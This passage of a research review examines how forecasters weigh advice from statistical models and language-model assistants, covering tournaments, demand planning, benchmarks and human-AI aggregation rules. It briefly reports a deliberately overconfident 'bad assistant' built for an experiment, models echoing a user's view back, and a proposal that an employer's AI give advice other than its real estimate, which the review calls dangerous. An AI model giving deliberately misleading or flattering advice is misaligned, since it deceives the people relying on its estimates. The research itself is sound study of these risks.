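Both the average and the spread of the forecasts can help estimate α. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way to one number, the spread shrinks. At an α of 0.86, it would fall from 20 points to about 17.

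The average α was 0.86, so people gave the model a weight of only about 0.14. The variance of the forecasts was 0.073 without the model and 0.052 with it, which implies a similar weight of about 0.16.

This is well below the average weights of a third to a half that participants gave to advice in the judge-advisor experiments Bailey and colleagues pooled, where participants recorded an estimate first. Forecasters can evidently discount a machine's advice heavily even when they have no recorded estimate to defend. The comparison is imperfect, though, because SAGE's volunteers could revise their forecasts at any time, and anyone returning to a question already had a forecast on record.

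The low figure could also arise without poor judgement, because both groups saw the same chart and people can extend a line by eye. Where the chart alone had led them close to the model's answer, seeing that answer added little. Abeliuk and colleagues also point out that their method can't separate confidence in one's own belief from distrust of the model.

Even with a low average, people could still over-rely on the model on particular questions. One question asked for the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar on 29 June 2018. Early on, the chart-only group and the group that could see the model made similar forecasts. As the date approached, the chart-only group moved towards the right answer, while the other group stayed closer to the model's forecast.

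### Better forecasters gave the model more weight

The researchers measured skill on 126 other questions for which nobody had a model or a chart. Other things being equal, forecasters in the more accurate half gave the model a weight of about 0.15, and those in the less accurate half about 0.07. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals took less advice than lay people did. The two results are compatible if people in expert jobs are not necessarily accurate forecasters, as the tournament data also suggested.

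The better forecasters also relied on the model a little more when it was more helpful. Abeliuk and colleagues measured the model's helpfulness on each question by the share of forecasters in the chart-only group that it beat. When helpfulness rose by one standard deviation, the better forecasters' weight on the model rose by about 0.05, from 0.15 to 0.20. For the others the rise was 0.015, which could be chance. This selectivity is part of what would make a forecaster worth having alongside a model, but the effect was small. Helpfulness, skill and the other factors the researchers considered together explained only about a sixth of the variation in weights.

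People also gave the model about 0.06 more weight when it supported the side they already favoured. If a group put the chance of "yes" at 70%, it gave more weight to a model forecast of 85% than to one of 55%. The effect was stronger among the less accurate forecasters.

A weight of 0.14 on the model was probably too little for most people, since the formula given earlier gives two equally accurate sources half the weight each, and the competition's models were at least as accurate as a typical forecaster. But in the researchers' simulations, trusting the model more would have helped on questions where it was good and hurt somewhat more on questions where it was poor. They suggest telling forecasters how well the model is likely to do on each kind of question. They also suggest encouraging, or even requiring, thorough research before anyone makes a forecast, because people's prior beliefs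 influenced them more than the model did. An analyst who did that research before opening the AI's estimate would only have to write down a forecast at that point to have recorded a judgement first.

### How accurate people, models and combinations were

In the 2019 trial, Benjamin and colleagues randomly assigned SAGE's forecasters to see charts only, charts with one model, or charts with several models they could adjust. Another team ran a comparison group of 538 people on a separate website with neither charts nor models. The scores below are how far forecasts were from the average for each question, in standard deviations. Lower is better, and the last column is the score that the best quarter equalled or beat.

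| | Mean | Median | Best quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No charts or models | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and one model | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Charts and adjustable models | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Seeing a model made very little difference to the average forecaster. The best quarter did somewhat better with one, and Benjamin and colleagues conclude that models help skilled forecasters but not average ones. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because they seem to have identified the skilled forecasters by the same scores they were comparing. Scores also varied more in the one-model group than in the charts group, which would make the best scores better and the worst scores worse. The wider spread may simply mean that some people used the model well and others badly. Abeliuk and colleagues' separate measure of skill is more reliable,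 but it shows who gave the model more weight, not who gained more from it.

On 153 trial questions that all the models covered, both ARIMA and an average of two simple models beat the average human forecast. They were slightly less accurate than the best combination of forecasts from people who had seen only charts, partly because faulty data sometimes caused the models to produce extreme forecasts.

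People and models tended to do well on different questions (the correlation between their scores was only 0.3), so a forecaster who knew when to trust each could have gained a lot. But the researchers searched for features of a question that would predict whether the model or the humans would do better, and found no clear pattern. A statistical classifier could pick out bad model forecasts somewhat better than chance, but only near the end, when it had many more results to learn from. An individual with a few dozen scored questions has much less data to learn from.

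SAGE's best combined forecast scored 0.307 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. This was about 10% better than the comparison group's best score of 0.340. When the researchers rebuilt the result in steps, a better formula for combining human forecasts accounted for about 31% of the gap. Adding SAGE's own forecasters brought the total to 97%, and mixing in the models' forecasts directly accounted for only the remaining 3%. SAGE's forecasters had charts, and many had models, but adding them also roughly doubled the number of people, which may explain part of the gain.

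A comparison limited to questions covered by SAGE's strongest model comes closer to isolating the effect of showing people a model. On those questions, the combined forecasts of people who could see a model before estimating were 6% more accurate than those of people who could not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore found no evidence that showing the advice first made the combined forecasts worse. It does not show whether the same people would have done better if they had recorded an estimate before seeing the advice.

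Training had a clearer effect than access to a model. A randomly chosen group took a course of about 30 minutes on probability, how each model worked, and how to avoid trusting models too much or too little. The rest read popular articles about forecasting. Trained forecasters were afterwards 0.56 standard deviations more accurate, but the course taught several things, so some or all of the gain may be unrelated to the models.

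### Decline, adopt or compromise

Abeliuk and colleagues' method assumes that everyone in a group moves the same fraction of the way to the model. Himmelstein and Budescu propose a two-stage account of advice-taking that drops this assumption. A person first makes a quick choice to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only someone who compromises goes on to the harder job of deciding how far to move. The average weight of advice is then

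share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average weight)

Two hypothetical teams both give an AI's advice an average weight of 0.30. In the first, 60% of forecasters keep their own forecast, 20% adopt the AI's and 20% move halfway to it. In the second, 10% keep their own and 90% move a third of the way. Everyone starts at 40%, which is the true chance, and the AI's forecast is 95%. The bad advice adds 0.076 to the first team's average expected Brier score (one-sided) and 0.030 to the second's. Four-fifths of the first team's loss comes from the 20% who adopted the AI's forecast.

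Stopping the copying would help protect the first team but not the second. Recording a judgement first might give people a number to keep, so that fewer adopt the AI's, or it might make those who compromise move less far towards the AI's number. If a study reports only a lower average weight on the AI's advice, readers can't tell which of these happened.

Himmelstein and Budescu used this account to reanalyse Logg and colleagues' data. The preference for algorithms came from the first stage. People were more likely to adopt an algorithm's number outright, but when they compromised, they did not give it more weight. The professionals showed this pattern as well as the lay people, but the professionals' low average weights had hidden it. People who discount advice on the whole may still sometimes copy it.

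People's stated preferences about advisers do not predict how much each adviser influences them. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* reports two studies on geopolitical forecasting. In the second, participants said they preferred advice that combined human and algorithmic sources to advice from either alone, in both politics and economics. This preference, like the others stated in those studies, had no effect on how persuasive they found each source. An organisation that surveys its forecasters about which adviser they trust would learn little about whose mistakes they will follow.

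### Company planners who see the software's number first

Professional demand planners forecast how much of each product their company will sell. They always receive the advice first, as a software forecast based on past sales, and then change it if they think it is wrong, often in a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production.

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain to see whether such changes help. The companies were a drug maker, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. According to the study's working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), the three manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, while the retailer adjusted 8% in one product group and 14% in another. The retailer's four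 forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, set out the results for managers. At the manufacturers, adjustments cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. That modest gain combined some very useful changes with many useless or harmful ones:

- Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference and sometimes made it worse.
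- Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones.
- More than a third of upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast of 600 units to 650 and the company sells 580.

If the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the gain would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which planners may pick up from sales and marketing staff. They also suspect planners made some of the small changes just to show they were doing their job.

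The retailer's results looked far worse, with upward adjustments raising the average error from 32% to 65%. But comparing its forecasts with actual sales was unfair to the forecasters, because they were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, not how much the shops were likely to sell.

These planners always saw the software's number first, but their obvious fault was interfering too much rather than deferring too much. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* cites laboratory evidence of the same habit, including an experiment in which people kept making adjustments even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

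Planners in the same data could still have anchored on the software's forecasts, even when their adjustments improved them. Suppose the software forecasts 500 units, and a planner knows of a promotion that will raise sales to 1,000. If she starts from 500 and stops at 700, her adjustment counts as a success because it brought the forecast closer to actual sales. If she had written down her own figure first, it might have been 950. The field data contain no such figures, so they can't show how much anchoring reduced planners' adjustments. They also don't show that larger adjustments would improve forecasts in general, because planners chose which forecasts to change, and Fildes and Goodwin think planners made large changes only when they had good information.

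Newer software uses machine learning, but the arrangement is much the same. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) is a field study of planners who could adjust AI-generated forecasts if they had relevant experience or knew something the system might have missed. The University of Arkansas's business school says in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* that intervening can help when managers know of a special event that the system does not, such as a strike at a supplier. A supervisor can also choose between the AI's forecast and the planner's revision, in which case the company keeps both numbers, as it does when planners record a judgement first. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) ran two experiments on this arrangement in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled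 forecasting*.

### A constant weight, with or without private information

Planners should override forecasting software when they have relevant information it lacks, such as news of a strike, and should usually accept its forecast otherwise. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) tested whether people make this distinction. Participants in an online experiment predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weights whether or not they had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. They therefore relied on the algorithm too much when they had such information and too little when they didn't, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

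Suppose the analyst has that habit and faces two questions about a rate cut. On the first, she and the AI have the same public evidence, which the AI correctly reads as a 70% chance of a cut and she misreads as 40%. On the second, the public evidence and both readings of it are the same, but she has also been to a small briefing where the governor sounded reluctant to cut. She correctly judges that such a remark is ten times as likely from a bank that will hold its rate as from one that will cut it, which lowers her estimate from 40% to 6%. Applying the same evidence to the AI's 70% gives 19%, which is the best estimate from all the evidence.

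| | Ordinary question | With the briefing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her own estimate | 40% | 6% |
| AI's estimate | 70% | 70% |
| Best estimate | 70% | 19% |
| Her forecast at a constant weight of 0.5 | 55% | 38% |
| Added to her expected Brier score | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The ideal weight on the AI is 1 for the first question and about 0.2 for the second. If the two kinds of question were equally common, the best constant weight would be about 0.34, which would remove only a fifth of her total loss. To do better, she has to weight the AI differently for each kind of question.

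Two changes reduced participants' error in later experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues. Showing participants which factors the algorithm used, though not how it used them, cut their error by 25%. A forecaster who can see that the algorithm didn't use information from a briefing knows that she has something to add. An intervention that steered people away from averaging their own forecast with the algorithm's, so that they departed from the algorithm only because of their private information, cut error by 34%.

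*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes a similar change to the question people answer. An organisation would ask them how far to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information they have and the algorithm lacks, instead of asking for a complete forecast. The paper proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that this gives more accurate predictions when human judgements contain random error. In the example, the analyst's misreading of the public evidence affects her complete forecast of 6% but not her estimate of how far the briefing should move the forecast.

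This is a problem for the usual way of recording a judgement first. An analyst who writes down 6% and then sees the AI's 70% has two complete forecasts, which she can easily average. She might do better to also write down the evidence behind her number and how much weight she gives each piece. If she does this before she sees the AI's estimate, the estimate can't influence how much weight she gives the briefing. She can then check which pieces of evidence the AI already had and adjust its 70% only for the others.

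Most companies don't keep even a simple version of such a record. In a survey of 149 forecasters that Fildes and Goodwin cite, 69% of companies claimed to note the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. The method could also go wrong. When planners at those four companies raised a forecast, they usually believed they had information the software lacked, such as the likely effect of a promotion, but more than a third of the time they should have lowered it.

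## Forecasters working with language models

A demand planner who gets a statistical forecast can accept or change it. A forecaster using a language model can also ask for its reasons, argue with them, have it search for evidence, or ask it to critique her own view. She can do this for almost any question, including one-off political events for which SAGE's designers had no statistical model.

*AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on language-model assistants for forecasters. It took place in November 2023, with members of the public and a model far weaker than today's. The best AI systems have since become about as accurate as the best human forecasters, so following AI advice is now less risky for a forecaster, and ignoring it is riskier.

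### A good assistant and a deliberately bad one

Schoenegger and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the answers of 991. Each person forecast six quantities for the end of December 2023, more than five weeks ahead. The researchers paid everyone $5 and gave $100 to three people drawn from the ten most accurate. They also assigned each participant at random to one of three chatbots:

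- *Good assistant:* GPT-4-Turbo, with instructions to work like a superforecaster by starting from similar past cases, weighing the evidence on both sides and giving a range.
- *Bad assistant:* the same model, with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar things had happened before.
- *Control:* an older and much weaker model, with instructions to be helpful but give no forecasts.

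Participants had to exchange at least one message with their chatbot and could exchange up to 25. GPT-4-Turbo had no internet access, and its training data ended in April 2023.

The researchers also asked both assistants for forecasts with no participant involved. The table compares the errors in those forecasts with the average errors of the people in each group. The researchers trimmed extreme errors and divided the rest by the spread of the control group's errors on the same question, so that they could compare errors in forecasts of share prices and flights.

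| Quantity | Good assistant's own forecast | Bad assistant's own forecast | Error, control | Error, good assistant | Error, bad assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing power | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
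| Commercial flights worldwide | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in December | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles to the dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average of all six | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Compared with the control group, people with the good assistant had 24% less error and people with the bad one had 28% less. The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance.

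The bitcoin question, which asked for the network's hash rate (a measure of the computing power behind the currency), had a large effect on this result. Some people seem to have answered with something like bitcoin's price in dollars. The median answer was about 100,000 times higher in the group with the bad assistant. That assistant tended to exaggerate, which happened to help on a question where many people guessed far too low. Without that question, the good assistant cut error by 41% and the bad one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers decided to leave the question out only after seeing the results, so this is weaker evidence than their planned analysis.

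### Why the bad assistant seemed to help

Even when the bitcoin question is excluded, the bad assistant appears to have made people more accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder, whatever the quality of its forecasts.

A simpler explanation is that it prevented wild guesses. Someone with no idea how many commercial flights there are in a day might be wrong by a factor of 50, so a number that is 46% too high would help her a great deal. Someone who already had a reasonable estimate would do worse if she moved towards it. An average error mixes these two people together, and the wild guesser counts for more. Medians give wild guesses much less influence, and with the bitcoin question left out they show a different pattern:

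| Error, five questions | Control | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of everyone's errors | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Average of each question's median | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The median error of people with the bad assistant was nearly twice that of the control group, which looks like overreliance. The bad assistant helped people who would otherwise have been very wrong, but it made the typical forecast worse. Skilled forecasters rarely miss by a factor of 50, so the medians are probably the better guide to how bad advice would affect them.

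The experiment can't show how closely people followed the advice. The assistants' answers varied between conversations, and people asked different things, so the number a participant saw may have been very different from the one in the table. That may be why people with the bad assistant did best on flights, although its forecast was much further off than the good assistant's. The control group also had a chatbot, so the study does not directly show whether either assistant was better than none.

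The study also provides little evidence about how forecasting skill affects the benefit of using an assistant. Before the main task, participants gave probabilities for three events, such as whether Mike Johnson would cease to be Speaker of the US House of Representatives by the end of the year, and guessed the average of others' answers. The researchers classed the better-scoring half as higher-skilled and found that the assistants helped both halves about equally. But in the control group, the higher-skilled half was not significantly more accurate on the six main questions, so the test hardly separated good forecasters from bad ones. The researchers acknowledge that such a short test can't identify consistently excellent forecasters.

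Participants had the chatbot open throughout, and Schoenegger and colleagues do not mention anyone recording an estimate for the six questions before consulting it. Some people probably formed a view first and others asked the chatbot straight away. The researchers could not compare these two groups or calculate a weight of advice for anyone.

### Asking a model to confirm a guess

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study of how people used language models in forecasting. The participants were 78 adults from Berkeley, California, just over half of them students. They worked in teams of three, but each person entered their own forecasts. Twelve teams had no AI, and 14 had one of four language models (two small open models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro). Each team received ten questions from a pool of 30 on Polymarket,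 a site where people bet real money on events. The questions covered economics, international relations and business, and closed between November 2025 and January 2026.

Ming then sorted the people with AI into three types by how they had worked. The scores are one-sided Brier scores multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time would score 25. Ming left out one participant, who had an impossible negative score.

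| | People | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4–15.0 |
| Deferred to the model | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7–11.0 |
| Used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6–42.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5–4.1 |
| The four models alone | – | 5.5 | – |
| Polymarket's prices | – | 3.5 | – |

People who deferred to the model scored higher than people without AI but much lower than the models alone, so Ming's summary is wrong to describe them as matching the model. Even the weakest of the four models scored 7.1, so these people must have either made the model's answers worse or prompted it less effectively.

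The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the model almost matched the market on average, and some beat it. According to Ming's notes, they explored what might break the usual pattern and what the market's prices might not reflect, while the model supplied the data. But those prices were public, so anyone could have scored about as well by copying them.

The people who used the model to check a prior guess did worse than people who had no AI, and worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. Ming thinks they used the model to strengthen their reasoning instead of challenging it. Recording a judgement first could go wrong in the same way. An analyst might write down 40%, ask the model whether that sounds reasonable, get a fluent list of reasons why it does, and move to 25%. As in Everett and colleagues' trial, the model may just be echoing a view it has been shown.

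The pilot can't show that this happened. Nobody recorded what the nine people believed before they used AI, so they may have been poor forecasters who would have scored 31.7 without it. Ming sorted people by type afterwards. Members of a team also influence one another, so nine people provide less evidence than nine independent cases would. The scores of the people without AI vary by only about one point, although with ten questions each, luck alone would normally spread them by several. Ming notes the low variation and presents the results as a basis for a larger study.

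Thirty other people used a small model that Ming's team had retrained to ask questions and withhold answers. Nine of them (30%) reasoned back and forth with it, compared with nine of 42 (21%) in the main study, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Withholding the model's answers stopped people from copying them, but also removed the benefit of copying. People who would otherwise have deferred to the model scored 14.9, no better than people without AI. Users rated the model 1 or 2 out of 10.

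### How accurate the advice now is

Until recently, a good forecaster had strong reasons to distrust a language model's estimate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models (GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 568 past questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Their one-sided Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, even though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. The combined forecast of the site's users scored 0.084. A forecaster as accurate as that crowd would have nearly doubled her Brier score by copying the best of the three models.

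In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that this gap had closed on its own benchmark, ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The benchmark compares probability forecasts from AI systems and people on two kinds of question: "dataset questions", which software generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market questions", which come from prediction sites. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

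The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The AI systems answered different questions two years later, so the institute relies on a statistical adjustment to compare the two groups. It warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and that the results suggest parity more than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment raised further objections in *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but several of its points are sound. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating had helped make them accurate in the original tournament. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are close to dataset questions. The AI systems also had access to market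 prices, and forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters' scores on ForecastBench with those of the market prices they were given. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Of those with enough market questions to judge, 442 had scored worse than the market price, and none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity between the two on these questions may therefore mean that both are about as good as the market, in which case an analyst who can already see the price would gain little from either.

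Metaculus made a more recent comparison in spring 2026, when it had ten professional forecasters answer 99 questions that AI systems, or bots, were also answering. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that had done best on other questions. A score of 0 means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

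| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters did better than bots on 64% of the spring questions. But the bots often won by more when they won, and the overall difference could be chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller difference. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

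The professionals in these contests may have been using AI themselves. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting systems, and describes its agent reading Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents for one question. Such a system can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week.

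The chatbot an analyst uses may be weaker than the top systems in these rankings. Metaculus also entered its own bots, each combining a general-purpose model with a news search and a standard prompt, and none made the top ten in spring. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

### When following the AI costs little

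These gains in accuracy change which mistake does more harm. The table gives invented examples, with errors in percentage points. A superforecaster working alone has an error of 20, and an ordinary analyst has an error of 25. The older model has an error of 28, and the newer system has an error of 20. The ratio of the older model's error to the superforecaster's is similar to that between the best model and the crowd in Spiro's data. The correlations between the human's and the AI's errors are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.75 from top to bottom.

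| | Ignores the AI | Moves 37% of the way | Moves halfway | Copies the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecaster, older model | 20.0 | 20.6 | 21.5 | 28.0 |
| Superforecaster, newer system | 20.0 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Ordinary analyst, newer system | 25.0 | 21.9 | 21.1 | 20.0 |

With the older model, the superforecaster did very badly by copying the advice and nearly as well as possible by ignoring it. With a system that is as accurate as she is and makes very similar errors, the weight she gives the advice hardly affects her accuracy on average. The ordinary analyst now does worst by ignoring the advice. If she moves 37% of the way toward it, as people did with neutrally described advice in Bailey and colleagues' data, she is almost two points less accurate than if she had copied it.

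Recording a judgement first is therefore harder to justify as a general precaution for ordinary analysts. If it makes them stay closer to their own estimates, it will usually make them less accurate. In the earlier example of a misread press release, recording first was worthwhile only if the AI made that sort of error on more than about one question in five. A system as accurate as a superforecaster probably makes such errors less often. For a superforecaster, recording first makes little difference unless it helps her recognise the questions on which the AI is wrong.

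Relying on AI is still riskier for some kinds of question, such as conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts at the institute think AI has probably not caught up with top superforecasters on them. After months of good AI forecasts about whether the central bank will cut its rate, an analyst may trust the AI just as much when she asks how likely a cut would be under a new governor, though she has less reason to. De Neufville adds that forecasting systems can't read some web pages, are sometimes too confident and can miss connections that people would make.

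Good Judgment's example of a better human forecast also concerns interest rates. Before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* fell below 90% for a time. The Fed did cut, but on a one-sided Brier scale a forecast of 90% scores only 0.01 worse than one of 100% when the event happens. When it doesn't, a forecast of 100% scores 1, the worst possible score. A few such meetings can't show that the superforecasters' confidence was justified.

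### Errors that people and models share

An AI's estimate can be accurate without being independent of the sources an analyst already uses. The *Financial Times* found that its AI system was about as accurate as the market on Fed decisions, but the system's explanation for one forecast was that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. If an analyst sees 70% in the futures market and 70% from such an AI, the second figure is not independent confirmation of the first.

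Asking a different model helps less than it seems to. In Spiro's data, the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, even though different companies had built them. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research and calls the models "a single oracle with noise". That comparison overstates how far the models shared mistakes, because some of the correlation comes from outcomes that nobody could have predicted. But the models did share at least one mistake, since all three put the chance of "yes" too high, by 7 to 14 points on average.

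People may give two AI advisers more combined weight than their own judgement, even when they record that judgement first. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants made a forecast about running a city, saw one or more pieces of advice and forecast again. In some rounds they saw advice labelled as coming from an employer's AI system and from their own personal assistant. The rule that best fitted their final forecasts gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first estimate, 0.37 to the employer's system and 0.28 to the personal assistant, so the two AIs together got almost two-thirds of the weight.

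Whether that is too much depends on how much the second AI adds. Suppose each AI has an error of 15 points. If their errors were independent, averaging their forecasts would reduce the error to 10.6 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging reduces it only to 14.1, so the second AI adds little.

The same paper proposes that an employer that can predict the personal assistant's advice should shift its own advice in the opposite direction. Suppose the right answer is 60, the employee starts at 70 and her assistant advises 80. With the weights above, she will finish at about 69 if the employer's system gives 60, and at about 62 if it gives 40. A simple version of this policy reduced the participants' average error. It would be dangerous with forecasters who score their advisers, because the 40 is not the system's real estimate. An analyst who recorded her own number and compared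 it with that 40 would draw the wrong conclusions about both her own judgement and the system's.

Recording a judgement first doesn't protect a forecaster from a mistake that she and the AI would each have made alone. Alexander gives an example from summer 2026, when top human and AI forecasters put a 5% chance on AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, during the year, and AI did solve one. An analyst who wrote down 5% and then saw the AI's 5% would have felt reassured, though both were wrong, possibly for the same reason.

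Spiro also looked for signs that language models had already influenced Metaculus's users. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards both the truth and what the three models later predicted. Once Spiro allowed for the movement towards the truth, the models' apparent influence was small and could have been chance. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Spiro also compared forecasts from just before ChatGPT's release with the first ones from February 2023 onwards, when few people can have been using it for forecasting. The result is weak evidence of how language models affect forecasters who now consult much better systems every day.

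### The experiment nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no published randomised trial in which forecasters with a proven record, such as superforecasters, used a language model and only some recorded a judgement first. Schoenegger and colleagues randomised the assistant but not the order of judgement and advice, and tested the public. Yan randomised the order, but with trainee teachers. The contests on ForecastBench and Metaculus pit people against AI, so they show how good the advice is but not how skilled people use it. Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* for using superforecasters and AI together. It says it keeps people involved in all its client work, but it has not published a comparison of ways to combine the two.

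Such a trial would have few people to draw on, so randomising questions might work better than randomising forecasters. Each forecaster would record her own estimate before seeing the AI's on half of her questions and see the AI's estimate first on the other half, so she would serve as her own comparison. The organisers would also have to decide what counts as "first". Forecasters who use AI for research could record an estimate before seeing the AI's probability, but they would already have read its account of the evidence. A strict version would withhold all AI help until they had recorded a number, so they would make that estimate without the research help that de Neufville values most.

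A study of whether recording a judgement first helps would also need many questions. With 99 questions in spring, Metaculus could estimate the gap between the professionals and the bots only to within about 3.6 points. If the effect of recording first varied as much from question to question, estimating it to within one point would take about 1,300 questions.

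## Combining separate human and AI judgements instead of revising one

When an analyst records her forecast first, her organisation has two separate numbers, her 40% and the AI's 70%, and she then decides how far to move towards the AI's. In the experiments so far, many people moved too little when the AI was good. Independent aggregation removes this revision step. The human and the AI judge the question without seeing each other's answers, and a fixed rule combines the two, much as the Delphi method and the IDEA protocol combine experts' final estimates.

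Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared one such rule with ordinary AI advice. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, although the difference could be due to chance in four of them.

### A second human breaks the tie

One way to make yes/no decisions is to have a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and makes the final decision. This gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second person only has to judge cases where the first two disagree.

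Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The final answer is right in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tiebreaker is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the tiebreaker is right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168.

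These add up to 0.826, so the rule is right about 83% of the time, more often than either a person or the AI alone. A second person is needed only when the first person and the AI disagree, which happens in 38% of cases, so each decision takes 1.38 people on average. If three people voted instead, with the third voting only when the first two disagreed, the majority would be right 78% of the time and each decision would take 2.42 people on average.

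The rule departs from the AI's answer only when both people disagree with it, so it beats the AI only if the people are usually right in those cases. If each person is right 70% of the time, this holds until the AI's accuracy reaches about 84%. Above that, an organisation would make fewer mistakes by following the AI.

### Results in ten datasets

The datasets contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Doctors judged skin lesions and growths found during colonoscopies. Lay people looked for fake videos, false headlines and deceptive hotel reviews, judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, Berger and colleagues applied the rule to every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI, then compared the rule's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

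The rule was more accurate by an average of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). The gain came from the third or so of cases in which the person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, advised people adopted its answer 34% of the time, while the tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own right answer 80% of the time, but the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The table combines these rates with how often each kind of disagreement arose, and adds two simple policies for comparison:

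| Correct decisions per 100 cases, disagreements only | AI right (21 cases) | AI wrong (13 cases) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always keep the person's answer | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Advised person decides | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Tiebreaker decides | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Always follow the AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |

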